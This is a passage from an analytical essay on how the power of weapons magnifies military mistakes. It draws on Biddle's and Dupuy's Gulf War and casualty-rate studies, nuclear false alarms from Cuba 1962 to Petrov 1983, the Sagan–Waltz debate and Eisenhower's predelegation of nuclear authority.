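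If its rules about sight, armour and gunnery are right, a simulation can show that a cause was strong enough to produce a result, but not that it decided the real war. These eight cases also all refight one battle on flat ground. Biddle had some further evidence from hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where a highly skilled opposing force simulating Soviet-type tanks nearly always beat American units with modern tanks.

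### Other explanations of the Gulf War

In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) answered four critics who had replied to him in *International Security*. By his account, one of them, Daryl Press, argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. Press cited Burqan as evidence that skill was enough, because US Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack there without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks had fired at American M1 tanks from close range and failed to penetrate their armour, which suggested that technology was also enough.

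Biddle's answer on Wadi al-Batin is convincing. At least 76 Iraqi tanks together scored only four to 11 hits at point-blank range, so the battle did not test a skilled defence. The Iraqis also knocked out four M1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. On Burqan, he replied that the Marines were defending and then striking Iraqis on the move, whereas the coalition mostly attacked prepared positions, where attackers normally suffer far heavier losses.

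Press and Biddle were also explaining different things. Press wanted to know why the victory was one-sided, and Biddle wanted to know why coalition losses were less than a tenth of those in earlier one-sided victories. Skill alone may well explain a one-sided victory, and by Biddle's own account it did in 1967.

In his reply to Press, Biddle added that Iraqi troops with American equipment would probably have done about as badly if they had used it with no more skill. On this view, the harm a mistake does depends on how deadly the weapons on the battlefield have become, even if the side that errs has weapons as good as its enemy's. That brings his thesis closer to McNamara's premise, which is about the power of weapons rather than a gap between two armies.

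Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, which in his view had left the Iraqis unable to move, bring up reinforcements or coordinate their actions. But about five Iraqi divisions moved into the path of the American advance after the ground war began. The Iraqis had also coordinated hardly better in their war with Iran, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel turned military historian, took a position between the two in *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997). He called the air war the most important contribution to the victory, but thought American forces would still have overwhelmed the Iraqis without it, probably in more than four days and with more than their 285 casualties. The outcome, he wrote, would have been "hardly less one-sided". One of Biddle's simulated cases supports him. In that case, the Iraqi crews were warned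 and returned to their vehicles, so the bombing lost its indirect effect, but the Americans still lost only about two vehicles. Air power may have mattered more to the Marines, most of whose tanks had no thermal sights.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had built a theory of war on one short battle. They instead explained the result by "situation awareness" (how well each side knew what was happening around it) and what Clausewitz called friction, the many small difficulties that disrupt plans in war. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about eight of his 40 pages and that their theory was too vague for any evidence to refute. He added that in both of their examples, Khafji and Burqan, the Iraqis had taken the coalition by surprise and lost anyway. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both Iraqi mistakes in the simulation affected which side saw the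 other first. Awareness therefore partly describes how those mistakes hurt the Iraqis.

Biddle's argument assumes that earlier armies made mistakes comparable to the Iraqis' and suffered less for them, but he admitted that differences in skill are hard to measure. Dupuy tried to measure them. He estimated the relative strength of two forces from their numbers, weapons and posture, calculated a second ratio from what each side achieved and lost in battle, and divided the second by the first. By this method, 100 German soldiers in the German offensive at Kursk in 1943 were equal to 240 Soviet soldiers with comparable equipment.

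Such a figure treats everything that numbers and weapons do not explain as troop quality. If the weapons of 1991 had magnified the effects of Iraqi mistakes, Dupuy's method would have attributed the difference to better American troops. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether the Iraqis fought unusually badly or suffered unusually severe consequences for ordinary mistakes.

### Why casualty rates fell

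Dupuy's best-known finding seems to contradict Biddle. Over the past four centuries weapons have become far more lethal, but the share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle has fallen. The *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) measures lethality as the number of casualties a weapon could cause in an hour if one person stood on every square metre in front of it. The index accounts for rate of fire, range, accuracy, reliability, mobility and the effect of a hit. An eighteenth-century flintlock scores 43, a Second World War machine gun 4,973, and a one-megaton nuclear bomb about 695 million.

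They then compared armies of 100,000 men:

| War | Lethality of the army (antiquity = 1) | Square metres per soldier | Daily battle casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 2.8 | 200 | 15% (winners), 20% (losers) |
| American Civil War | 7.2 | 257.5 | 13% |
| First World War | 117 | 2,475 | 4% (US divisions) |
| Second World War | 641 | 27,500 | 1.2% (US divisions) |
| Arab-Israeli War, 1973 | 825 | 35,000 | 1.5% (Israel), 1.9% (Egypt), 2.5% (Syria) |

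The army of 1973 had 825 times the killing power of an ancient one but occupied 3,500 times as much ground. *Dupuy's Verities* (Woodford, 2019) quotes Dupuy's complaint that many writers on military technology overlook this dispersion and so expect deadlier firepower to cause more deaths.

Armies did not always adapt in time. In the mid-nineteenth century, a new pointed bullet raised the effective range of an infantryman's weapon from under 200 metres to over 1,000. American daily casualties rose from 8 percent in the Mexican War of the 1840s to 13 percent in the Civil War. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study that Dupuy directed, found that armies tended to adopt a weapon 15 to 20 years after its invention. They then needed more time to fit their tactics to it. By that account, they did not fully absorb the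 rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery of the nineteenth century until 1918. A commander who kept his men in close lines during those decades was following accepted practice, but more of his men were killed or wounded as a result.

Lower daily losses did not always make a war less deadly. American ground troops in the First World War lost 4 percent of their strength per day of battle, less than a third of the Civil War rate. Yet they lost 53 percent over a year, compared with 24 percent in the Civil War, because battles that had once lasted a day or two now lasted weeks.

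Dispersion also explains less than Dupuy supposed. Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, examined a database of 605 engagements. He found that soldiers stood about as close together in the American Civil War as under Napoleon but suffered lower daily losses, although rifles had become more accurate. He tried to fit a formula linking dispersion to casualties and "could not get any type of fit". He proposed that armies had lowered their chance of being hit by spreading out, fighting from farther away and using more cover and concealment.

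Dupuy's own figures point to the same gap. An army's killing power per square metre was more than three times as high in the First World War as in Napoleon's time, yet daily casualties fell by about three quarters. Something besides extra space must have protected the soldiers. In a later article, *Dispersion versus Lethality*, Lawrence still concluded that changes in deployment and defence had outweighed the growth in lethality.

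Dupuy's finding and Biddle's can both be true, because a casualty rate averages over units that blundered and units that did not. Suppose that in an old war 20 percent of units are caught in the open on a given day and lose 30 percent of their men, while the rest lose none. The army loses 6 percent of its men. In a later war, deadlier weapons kill 90 percent of a unit caught in the open, but armies have learned to hide and only 1 percent of units are caught. The army now loses 0.9 percent, an 85 percent drop, even though a unit that is caught loses three times the share of its men that it would have lost in the old war.

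On this reading, the Iraqi army at 73 Easting had not adapted. It failed at cover and concealment, one of Lawrence's three protections, and suffered losses that better-trained armies had learned to avoid. The fall in casualty rates is also good evidence that armies learn from their mistakes, since they survived each new weapon long enough to change how they fought.

Dupuy's figures fit less well with Biddle's suggestion that technology has gradually widened the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. If it had, the gap between winners' and losers' casualty rates should also have widened over time. Around 1630 losers suffered 30 percent casualties a day and winners 15 percent, a ratio of two to one. In 1973 Egypt's rate was about 1.3 times Israel's, and Syria's about 1.7 times. These rates are an imperfect test, because a beaten army may surrender or run before its losses mount. But they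 show no widening up to 1973, so the steep penalty for error that Biddle found in 1991 may have been new, or peculiar to battles like 73 Easting.

Small armed drones, which both sides use in Ukraine, may weaken the protection that Biddle's faultless defence relied on. A tank in a deep trench is hidden from a gunner on the ground but not from a camera overhead. If armies follow Dupuy's pattern, they will spread out further and hide better, and average losses may fall again even as units that fail to hide suffer more. But a small drone usually destroys one vehicle or position at a time, whereas Iraq lost most of a brigade in one evening because of the mistakes at 73 Easting. An army that loses vehicles one at a time has more chance to notice its mistakes before the next one is hit.

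### What accuracy changes

Accuracy is the one part of weapon power that can make an attack less harmful. Engineers often describe it by the radius within which half of a weapon's shots land. Suppose a bomb destroys a building if it lands within 10 metres of the centre. With a half-radius of *r* metres, and misses spread evenly in all directions, the chance that one bomb destroys the building is:

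1 − 0.5^((10/*r*)²)

If *r* is 100 metres, each bomb has about a 0.7 percent chance of hitting the building, so the attackers need 145 bombs on average. If *r* is 3 metres, one bomb is almost certain to be enough. When the building is the right target, the more accurate weapon therefore means about 144 fewer bombs landing elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

When the building is the wrong target, better accuracy doesn't help the people inside. If the attackers keep bombing until they destroy it, those people die whether or not the bombs are accurate. If the attackers have only one bomb, better accuracy raises the chance of destroying the building from 1 percent to near certainty.

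As aim improves, wrongly chosen targets account for a larger share of the remaining harm. Suppose that 5 percent of an army's attacks target the wrong building and kill the six people inside, and that stray bombs kill another nine people per attack. The average is then 9 + 0.05 × 6, or 9.3 deaths per attack, and wrong choices cause about 3 percent of them. If more accurate bombs cut the stray deaths to 0.3 per attack, the average falls to 0.6 and wrong choices cause half of it. Even perfect aim would prevent only the other half. The army would also lose the whole gain if its commanders ordered 16 times as many attacks because each one did so much less harm.

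Commanders with less deadly weapons would have some reason to order more attacks, because weaker evidence can justify an attack when a false alarm does less harm. Like a checkpoint guard who has a rifle but can't call in an air strike, they would make more mistakes, but each would kill fewer people.

The Americans at 73 Easting worked in much the same way. They hit with 182 of their 215 shots, or 85 percent, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. Their standard procedure was to fire at any sand mound, even if they had not identified a target behind it. This was a sensible rule in an open desert, where firing at an empty mound wasted only a shell and an occupied one might hide a tank. In a village, firing at walls in the same way would kill whoever was behind them, and better gunnery would make those deaths more certain. Even in the desert, accurate guns did not protect the Americans from errors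 of identification. The Iraqis destroyed one Bradley, and the regiment lost a second vehicle, apparently to American fire.

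## Nuclear weapons and mistakes that leave no chance to learn

McNamara said that with nuclear weapons, one mistake destroys nations. This is not literally true, because armed forces have made many mistakes with nuclear weapons and none has led to a nuclear war. His premise is more defensible if it covers only the last mistake in a chain, the one that starts the war. The chance of that mistake depends on how far the earlier ones went and what stopped them. Historians have revised the popular accounts of several well-known cases.

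### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Four Soviet submarines were already on their way to the island, each with one nuclear torpedo. On October 27 American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Forty years later Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, told reporters that the US military "did not have a clue" that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon (Los Angeles Times, *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*).

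In the best-known account, the danger came while the submarine was still under water. Vadim Orlov, who headed its radio-intercept team, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) reports Orlov's story that Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. Blanton, quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". In Orlov's account Savitsky made the decision himself, though many retellings describe the consultation as a vote that Arkhipov blocked.

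A second version places the danger after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) published a translation of Arkhipov's only public account, a talk from 1997. He described American planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shining searchlights and firing more than 300 shells past the boat. The captain was blinded and could not understand what was happening. He said a captain in that position could have ordered an emergency dive, and once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the planes had fired at it or beside it.

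Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky did order a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

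American ships' logs confirm the chase and the surfacing, but the evidence for Savitsky's order consists of memories recorded decades later. Neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the tower. Arkhipov was, but he mentioned neither the order nor his own part in stopping it. He had a motive for saying little, since he regarded the published story as part of a plot to defame Soviet officers. The two versions disagree about where the crucial moment took place. Other boats may have been dangerous too. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once.

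In both versions, people created the danger and a person helped to remove it, as did a blocked stairway if Ketov was right. A nuclear torpedo would have sunk American warships, but it would not have destroyed a nation unless leaders in Washington and Moscow had then decided, on the worst day of the crisis, to escalate further.

The other danger came from an intelligence failure. American intelligence never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from October 4 to December 1, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). McNamara told Errol Morris that he learned only in 1992 that there had been 162 warheads, including 90 tactical ones, meant for battlefield use.

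In the lecture *Blundering into Disaster*, McNamara (1987) recalled that most of Kennedy's advisers had wanted to bomb the missile sites. They recognised that an invasion would almost certainly have to follow, perhaps with 25,000 American casualties. They did not know that the defenders had nuclear weapons to use against a landing, and McNamara still did not know this when he gave the lecture.

Kennedy chose the blockade instead, so his judgement averted a danger he did not know about. The presence of the warheads is well established, but nobody can know whether Soviet troops would have fired them. Beloborodov, a Soviet commander in Cuba, later said that using the tactical weapons would have been "the beginning of the end" and that only madmen could start a nuclear war. McNamara was less sure, and asked who could say that a lieutenant whose forces were about to be destroyed would not have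 ordered them to fire.

### Test data on the warning screens, November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) gathers data from satellites and radars and warns other command posts of missile attacks. On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

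The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack when the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The archive's report calls the usual explanation, that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats it. The archive's account points to the organisation's decision to test software on the computers used to detect a real attack, rather than to one person's slip.

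The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the satellites and radars had detected nothing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, some officers were sceptical from the start because tension with Moscow was low.

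Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone him, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

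Gates heard the story of the call from Brzezinski and connected it with the exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dates it to November 1979. But Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, links the call to June 3, 1980. That alarm began at about 2:25 in the morning in Washington, and Odom listened to the conference call that night. Screens showed 220 missiles at one command post and 2,020 at another, and these numbers resemble those in the story. The call may well have happened, but historians who use it as evidence about the 1979 alarm may be describing a call made during the 1980 one.

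### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a circuit that cost 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, and different command posts received different numbers. Podvig reconstructed the night of June 3 from documents that disagree on some of the times:

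| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controls the bombers, show 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The bomber command's screens have cleared; crews shut off their engines but stay on board |
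| 2:31 | The screens show 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | Pentagon screens show 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
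| 2:58 | The last alert ends |

At one point a screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the episode and concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the country had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly recognised the machines' error. They wrote that every command post realised within minutes that the data were wrong, since the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and the posts were receiving different figures.

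Podvig asked why those people needed 33 minutes. Officers at the bomber command could see data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack, yet they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. He found no good reason for the threat assessment conference, which brings in the most senior officers, but Hart and Goldwater said the duty officer called it to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig took the night as evidence that people can easily follow a checklist over their own judgement, and that having a "human in the loop" guarantees little.

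The first order to start engines is easy to defend, because even weak evidence justifies a step that does little harm and that crews can reverse. The second is harder to defend. On June 6 NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it did. The bomber command sent its crews to their aircraft again. It kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended, even though, as Podvig noted, everybody knew the system was producing false messages.

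Such alerts also risk provoking a response that the people ordering them cannot control. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own. One official could only hope that the Soviets "have the safeguards we do".

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), were more worried than the senators. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could have been right, since sending up bombers too early would have been a premature reaction but still many steps short of a nuclear attack.

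The military did learn from these alarms. NORAD had launched fighters in November 1979 but launched none in June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a new $16 million test centre, built away from the live computers, and a new format for the line checks. Hart and Goldwater reported that NORAD also installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of knowing. Under most conditions, the bomber command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data before sending out the crews.

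Near misses gave the military some of the learning period that McNamara thought impossible, but improvements came slowly. GAO found that NORAD's new computer system was five years late, partly because the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard computers that could not meet its needs.

The engineers may also not have found the whole fault. They blamed the chip, but Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig pointed out that a chip inserting twos does not fully explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles on May 28 and another showed 6 on June 6.

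### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later explained that an American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five, and that he distrusted the new satellites. His crew had also looked at the satellite picture and seen no launch. Investigators reportedly found that software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

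Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm to the General Staff, which had received such alarms before. Three levels of command above Petrov could still have rejected it. Even if they had believed it, Soviet procedures allowed them at most to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The leadership would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

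The Soviet Union could wait because it planned to retaliate with whatever survived an attack, and that policy probably protected the world more than any one officer did. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers to survive, but believed that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In terms of the firing rule, the harm from waiting was small compared with the harm from starting a war by mistake.

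Podvig's argument relies on how the system was supposed to work, but frightened leaders may not follow their own plans, and the autumn of 1983 was a tense time. He also acknowledged that documents on Soviet accidents are almost nonexistent and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Still, nobody has found evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on the alarm.

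Podvig raised similar doubts about the Norwegian rocket of 1995, the only case Barrett and colleagues had for estimating how Russian leaders might react to a false alarm in calm times. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, but no disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed this. There is some evidence that his staff demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day.

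Less famous Soviet cases show more about how people behave. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The site reported a missile attack from China, and a higher command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

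### What stopped the alarms

Both people and machines caused these dangers, and in nearly every case someone removed the danger by checking a source of information that the original error had not affected. Arkhipov watched the American ships while Savitsky was trying to get below, NORAD's staff checked the sensor data, and Petrov's crew looked at the satellite picture.

The check that ended the June 1980 alarm was simple enough that the bomber command then wrote it down as a rule, and a computer could follow the same rule. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate in advance because he drew on a general idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which the warning software did not contain. These cases therefore support having a second check that uses different information, but they do not establish that only a person can stop a false alarm.

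These incidents were also all false alarms, so nobody knows whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. The 29 command centres that ignored a mistaken order might have ignored a genuine one, and Petrov's distrust of his equipment would have been dangerous if the missiles had been real. Hart and Goldwater likewise questioned whether American officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

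### Near failure, good safeguards or luck

Scholars who agree on most of these facts still disagree about why no nuclear war has happened.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, based his answer on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow, a sociologist, originated the theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems where a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Scharre later applied this theory to autonomous weapons. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can complicate such a system and so create new ways for it to fail.

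The American alarms fit that warning well. The 1979 alarm came from testing the warning software, the June 3 alarm from messages meant to check the lines, and the June 6 alarm from an attempt to find the fault. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes an earlier case from the Cuban crisis. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape was simulating such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 NORAD was still running test data and real warnings on the same machines.

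According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise eleven weeks before the June 1980 alarm, and one of them seemed to be heading for the United States. Sagan also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape had avoided asking what was wrong with the system.

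Officials who credited the safeguards could cite the many alarms that did not escalate. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four situations led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. To be convincing, a false alarm would have had to appear on both the satellites, which detect heat, and the radars, which track objects. Brown told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", but also warned him to expect more false alarms.

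The two sides disagree mainly about whether the safeguards would fail together. Suppose a false alarm has to get past four checks, and each check lets through one false alarm in ten. If the checks are independent, one false alarm in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a crisis makes everyone more willing to believe in an attack, so that each check fails half the time, one in 16 gets through. People stopped the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet ones of the 1970s, but these happened outside any acute crisis, so they are weak evidence of how the checks would work in one. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought that American plans to launch during an attack, which took hold in the late 1970s, had weakened the requirement to confirm that the attack was real.

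Perrow's theory fits the cases less well on speed. In June 1980 the failure spread slowly enough for officers to confer for half an hour, and the Soviet policy of waiting gave people even more time. Governments can build such delays into their systems, so a nuclear accident need not be as inevitable as the theory implies.

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues that scholars and officials have underestimated the role of luck. He thinks people who treat every crisis that ended well as proof of good control become overconfident about the next one. McNamara took the same view of Cuba, telling Morris that luck had prevented nuclear war. *Surviving the Unmanageable* differs in part. It attributes the peaceful end of Cold War crises to empathy, restraint and clear communication, but says these would probably not be enough today.

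We can test the claim about luck by asking, for each case, whether a small change in circumstances would have changed the outcome. It may have done so on B-59, because if Ketov's account is right, an empty stairway might have let Savitsky get below and give his order before Arkhipov could stop him. A small change probably would not have altered the outcome of the 1983 alarm, because a less sceptical officer in Petrov's place would still have had several levels of command above him and a policy of waiting.

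Counting the years without a nuclear war cannot settle the dispute. Bennett compares nuclear close calls to space shuttle flights, which were also too few to give a good estimate of the risk. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke up on the twenty-fifth, in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the same kind of seal that failed on *Challenger* on several earlier flights, but managers had taken the safe landings as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

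### Whether fear makes leaders careful

McNamara argued as if the chance of a mistake did not depend on how much harm it would do. The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis gave reasons to think the chance falls as the harm rises.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that countries often start conventional wars because their leaders wrongly expect to win at a bearable cost. A leader who faces nuclear weapons can see without careful calculation that a war could destroy his country. Waltz even expected that if someone did fire a few warheads, the shock would sober the leaders on both sides and they would stop, in which case one mistake would not destroy nations. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that neither side can win a war once each can retaliate after any attack, so both have strong reasons to avoid crises and to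 settle those that occur.

McNamara's own memories of the Cuban crisis support them. When a Soviet tanker refused to stop at the blockade line, Kennedy let it through. Khrushchev sent a long, emotional message comparing the two countries to men pulling on a knotted rope and tightening the knot until neither could undo it. He then withdrew the missiles. McNamara granted that a well-informed and "coolly rational" leader was unlikely to start a nuclear war, but said that leaders in a severe crisis are likely to be neither.

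Fidel Castro is a harder case for Waltz to explain. McNamara told Morris that in 1992 he had asked Castro whether he would have advised Khrushchev to use the nuclear weapons in Cuba if the Americans attacked. Castro said he had in fact done so, knowing that Cuba would be totally destroyed. Castro did not control the weapons, and Khrushchev did not take his advice, but understanding the harm had not made Castro careful.

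Fear can also tempt leaders to take risks. Jervis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, recognised that a government can deliberately make a crisis more dangerous so that the other side backs down first. Each side may then go further than it otherwise would because it expects the other to be cautious.

The most important reply to Waltz is that leaders do not handle the weapons themselves. On October 27, 1962, while Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without asking Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and fighters went up to meet it. That evening Savitsky was on the tower of B-59. Neither leader had ordered any of this. One of Sagan's central arguments in his published debate with Waltz was that the organisations that look after nuclear weapons have their own routines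 and interests, which do not always match the state's.

Waltz could answer that frightened leaders pay for better safeguards. Some evidence supports this. According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But nobody could measure whether the system met that target.

Fear of a surprise attack also led governments to prepare to act faster. Podvig argued about the American alarms that if officers believe an attack may come at any minute, that belief will influence both the checklists they write and their judgement. The harm a war would do makes a president reluctant to start one, but fear of that harm can also leave his officers less time to find out whether a war has started.

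For Waltz's argument to outweigh McNamara's, nuclear weapons must reduce the chance of war by a larger factor than they increase its harm. Suppose that without them the great powers would fight a war that killed 50 million people once every 50 years, an average of a million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, nuclear weapons would lower that average only if such a war happened less than once in 1,000 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. Even if the risk had been ten times that limit, or 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over those years would have been 46 percent.

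## Who may order the use of a weapon, and how that depends on its power

Armies usually reserve the decision to use the most harmful weapons for the most senior people. A rifleman decides for himself when to fire, within his orders. A general may have to approve an air strike near houses, and in the United States only the president may order a nuclear attack. Senior people have more advisers and know more about the wider situation, and they answer to the government for the result.

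Asking them takes time, though, and a target can escape or an enemy can strike while the commander waits. Suppose a share *a* of a local commander's attacks are wrong, and a review by headquarters lowers that share to *b*. If a wrong attack does harm *H* and the wait costs *C* on average, he should refer the decision upward when:

(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *C*

If the review cuts wrong attacks from 5 to 2 percent and waiting for it leads to an average of 0.3 deaths, the commander should refer any attack that would kill more than 10 people if it were wrong. A more powerful weapon raises *H*, the number of people a wrong attack would kill, so more decisions should go to a superior. Waiting leads to more deaths (*C*) when the enemy is faster, and the commander should then refer fewer attacks.

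A review can also add errors if headquarters knows less than the officer who can see the target. Once an enemy has destroyed the headquarters or cut communications with it, a commander who needs its approval cannot attack.

### Always and never

With nuclear weapons, both *H* and *C* are enormous. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) described the result to a US Senate committee as the "always/never dilemma". A country must be sure it can always use its weapons when its leader orders it to, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise, an enemy who thinks a first strike would make them unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. But the country must also be sure nobody will ever use one by accident or without authority.

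Some safety measures do little to weaken the "always" side, the assurance that a weapon will work when properly ordered. American warheads carry sensors that block a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, fall and change of altitude of a real attack, so a bomb accidentally dropped on a runway should not explode. Rules about who may order a weapon's use usually involve a harder tradeoff. Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the example of letting lower commander​s use nuclear weapons without orders from above. This may defeat an enemy's plan to kill the leadership, but it raises the risk that someone confused in battle will fire.

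Suppose, to illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, that a president has a 30 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack with working communications. If seven commanders hold the authority instead, each with the same independent 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one can order retaliation is 92 percent. But if the president and each commander have a one in 1,000 chance per year of giving the order wrongly, spreading the authority raises the yearly risk of a wrongful order from 0.1 to about 0.7 percent.

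The dilemma leaves out the mistake McNamara feared most, which is a president ordering an attack because he believes a false warning. The order would be valid and the weapons would work as designed, so the system would meet both demands. Davis (2019) named this third danger separately in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* and wanted the modernisation of American nuclear command to put more weight on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment", as well as on control and on preventing accidents.

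### Eisenhower's permission in advance

Predelegation is advance permission to use a weapon under stated conditions without asking again. A leader who gives it authorises an attack "without knowing exactly when and how" it will happen, according to *Understanding Cyber Conflict*.

President Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in advance in the mid-1950s, for the defence of American airspace. War plans of the time relied on thousands of air-defence weapons to stop Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The warheads on these weapons were small by nuclear standards, and a pilot who met a bomber had minutes to fire.

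On May 22, 1957 Eisenhower signed a much wider authorisation, and officials spent three years turning it into instructions. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published them, with some passages still secret, eight years after the National Security Archive first requested them. The commanders who received the authority included the heads of the bomber force and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons without asking if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him, and one of these things had happened:

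- a submarine had launched missiles at the United States
- missiles or aircraft had attacked a major American force
- Soviet or Chinese forces had begun a "major assault" in a foreign area that major American forces occupied
- an enemy had made a nuclear attack on the United States itself

The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or whoever was acting for him.

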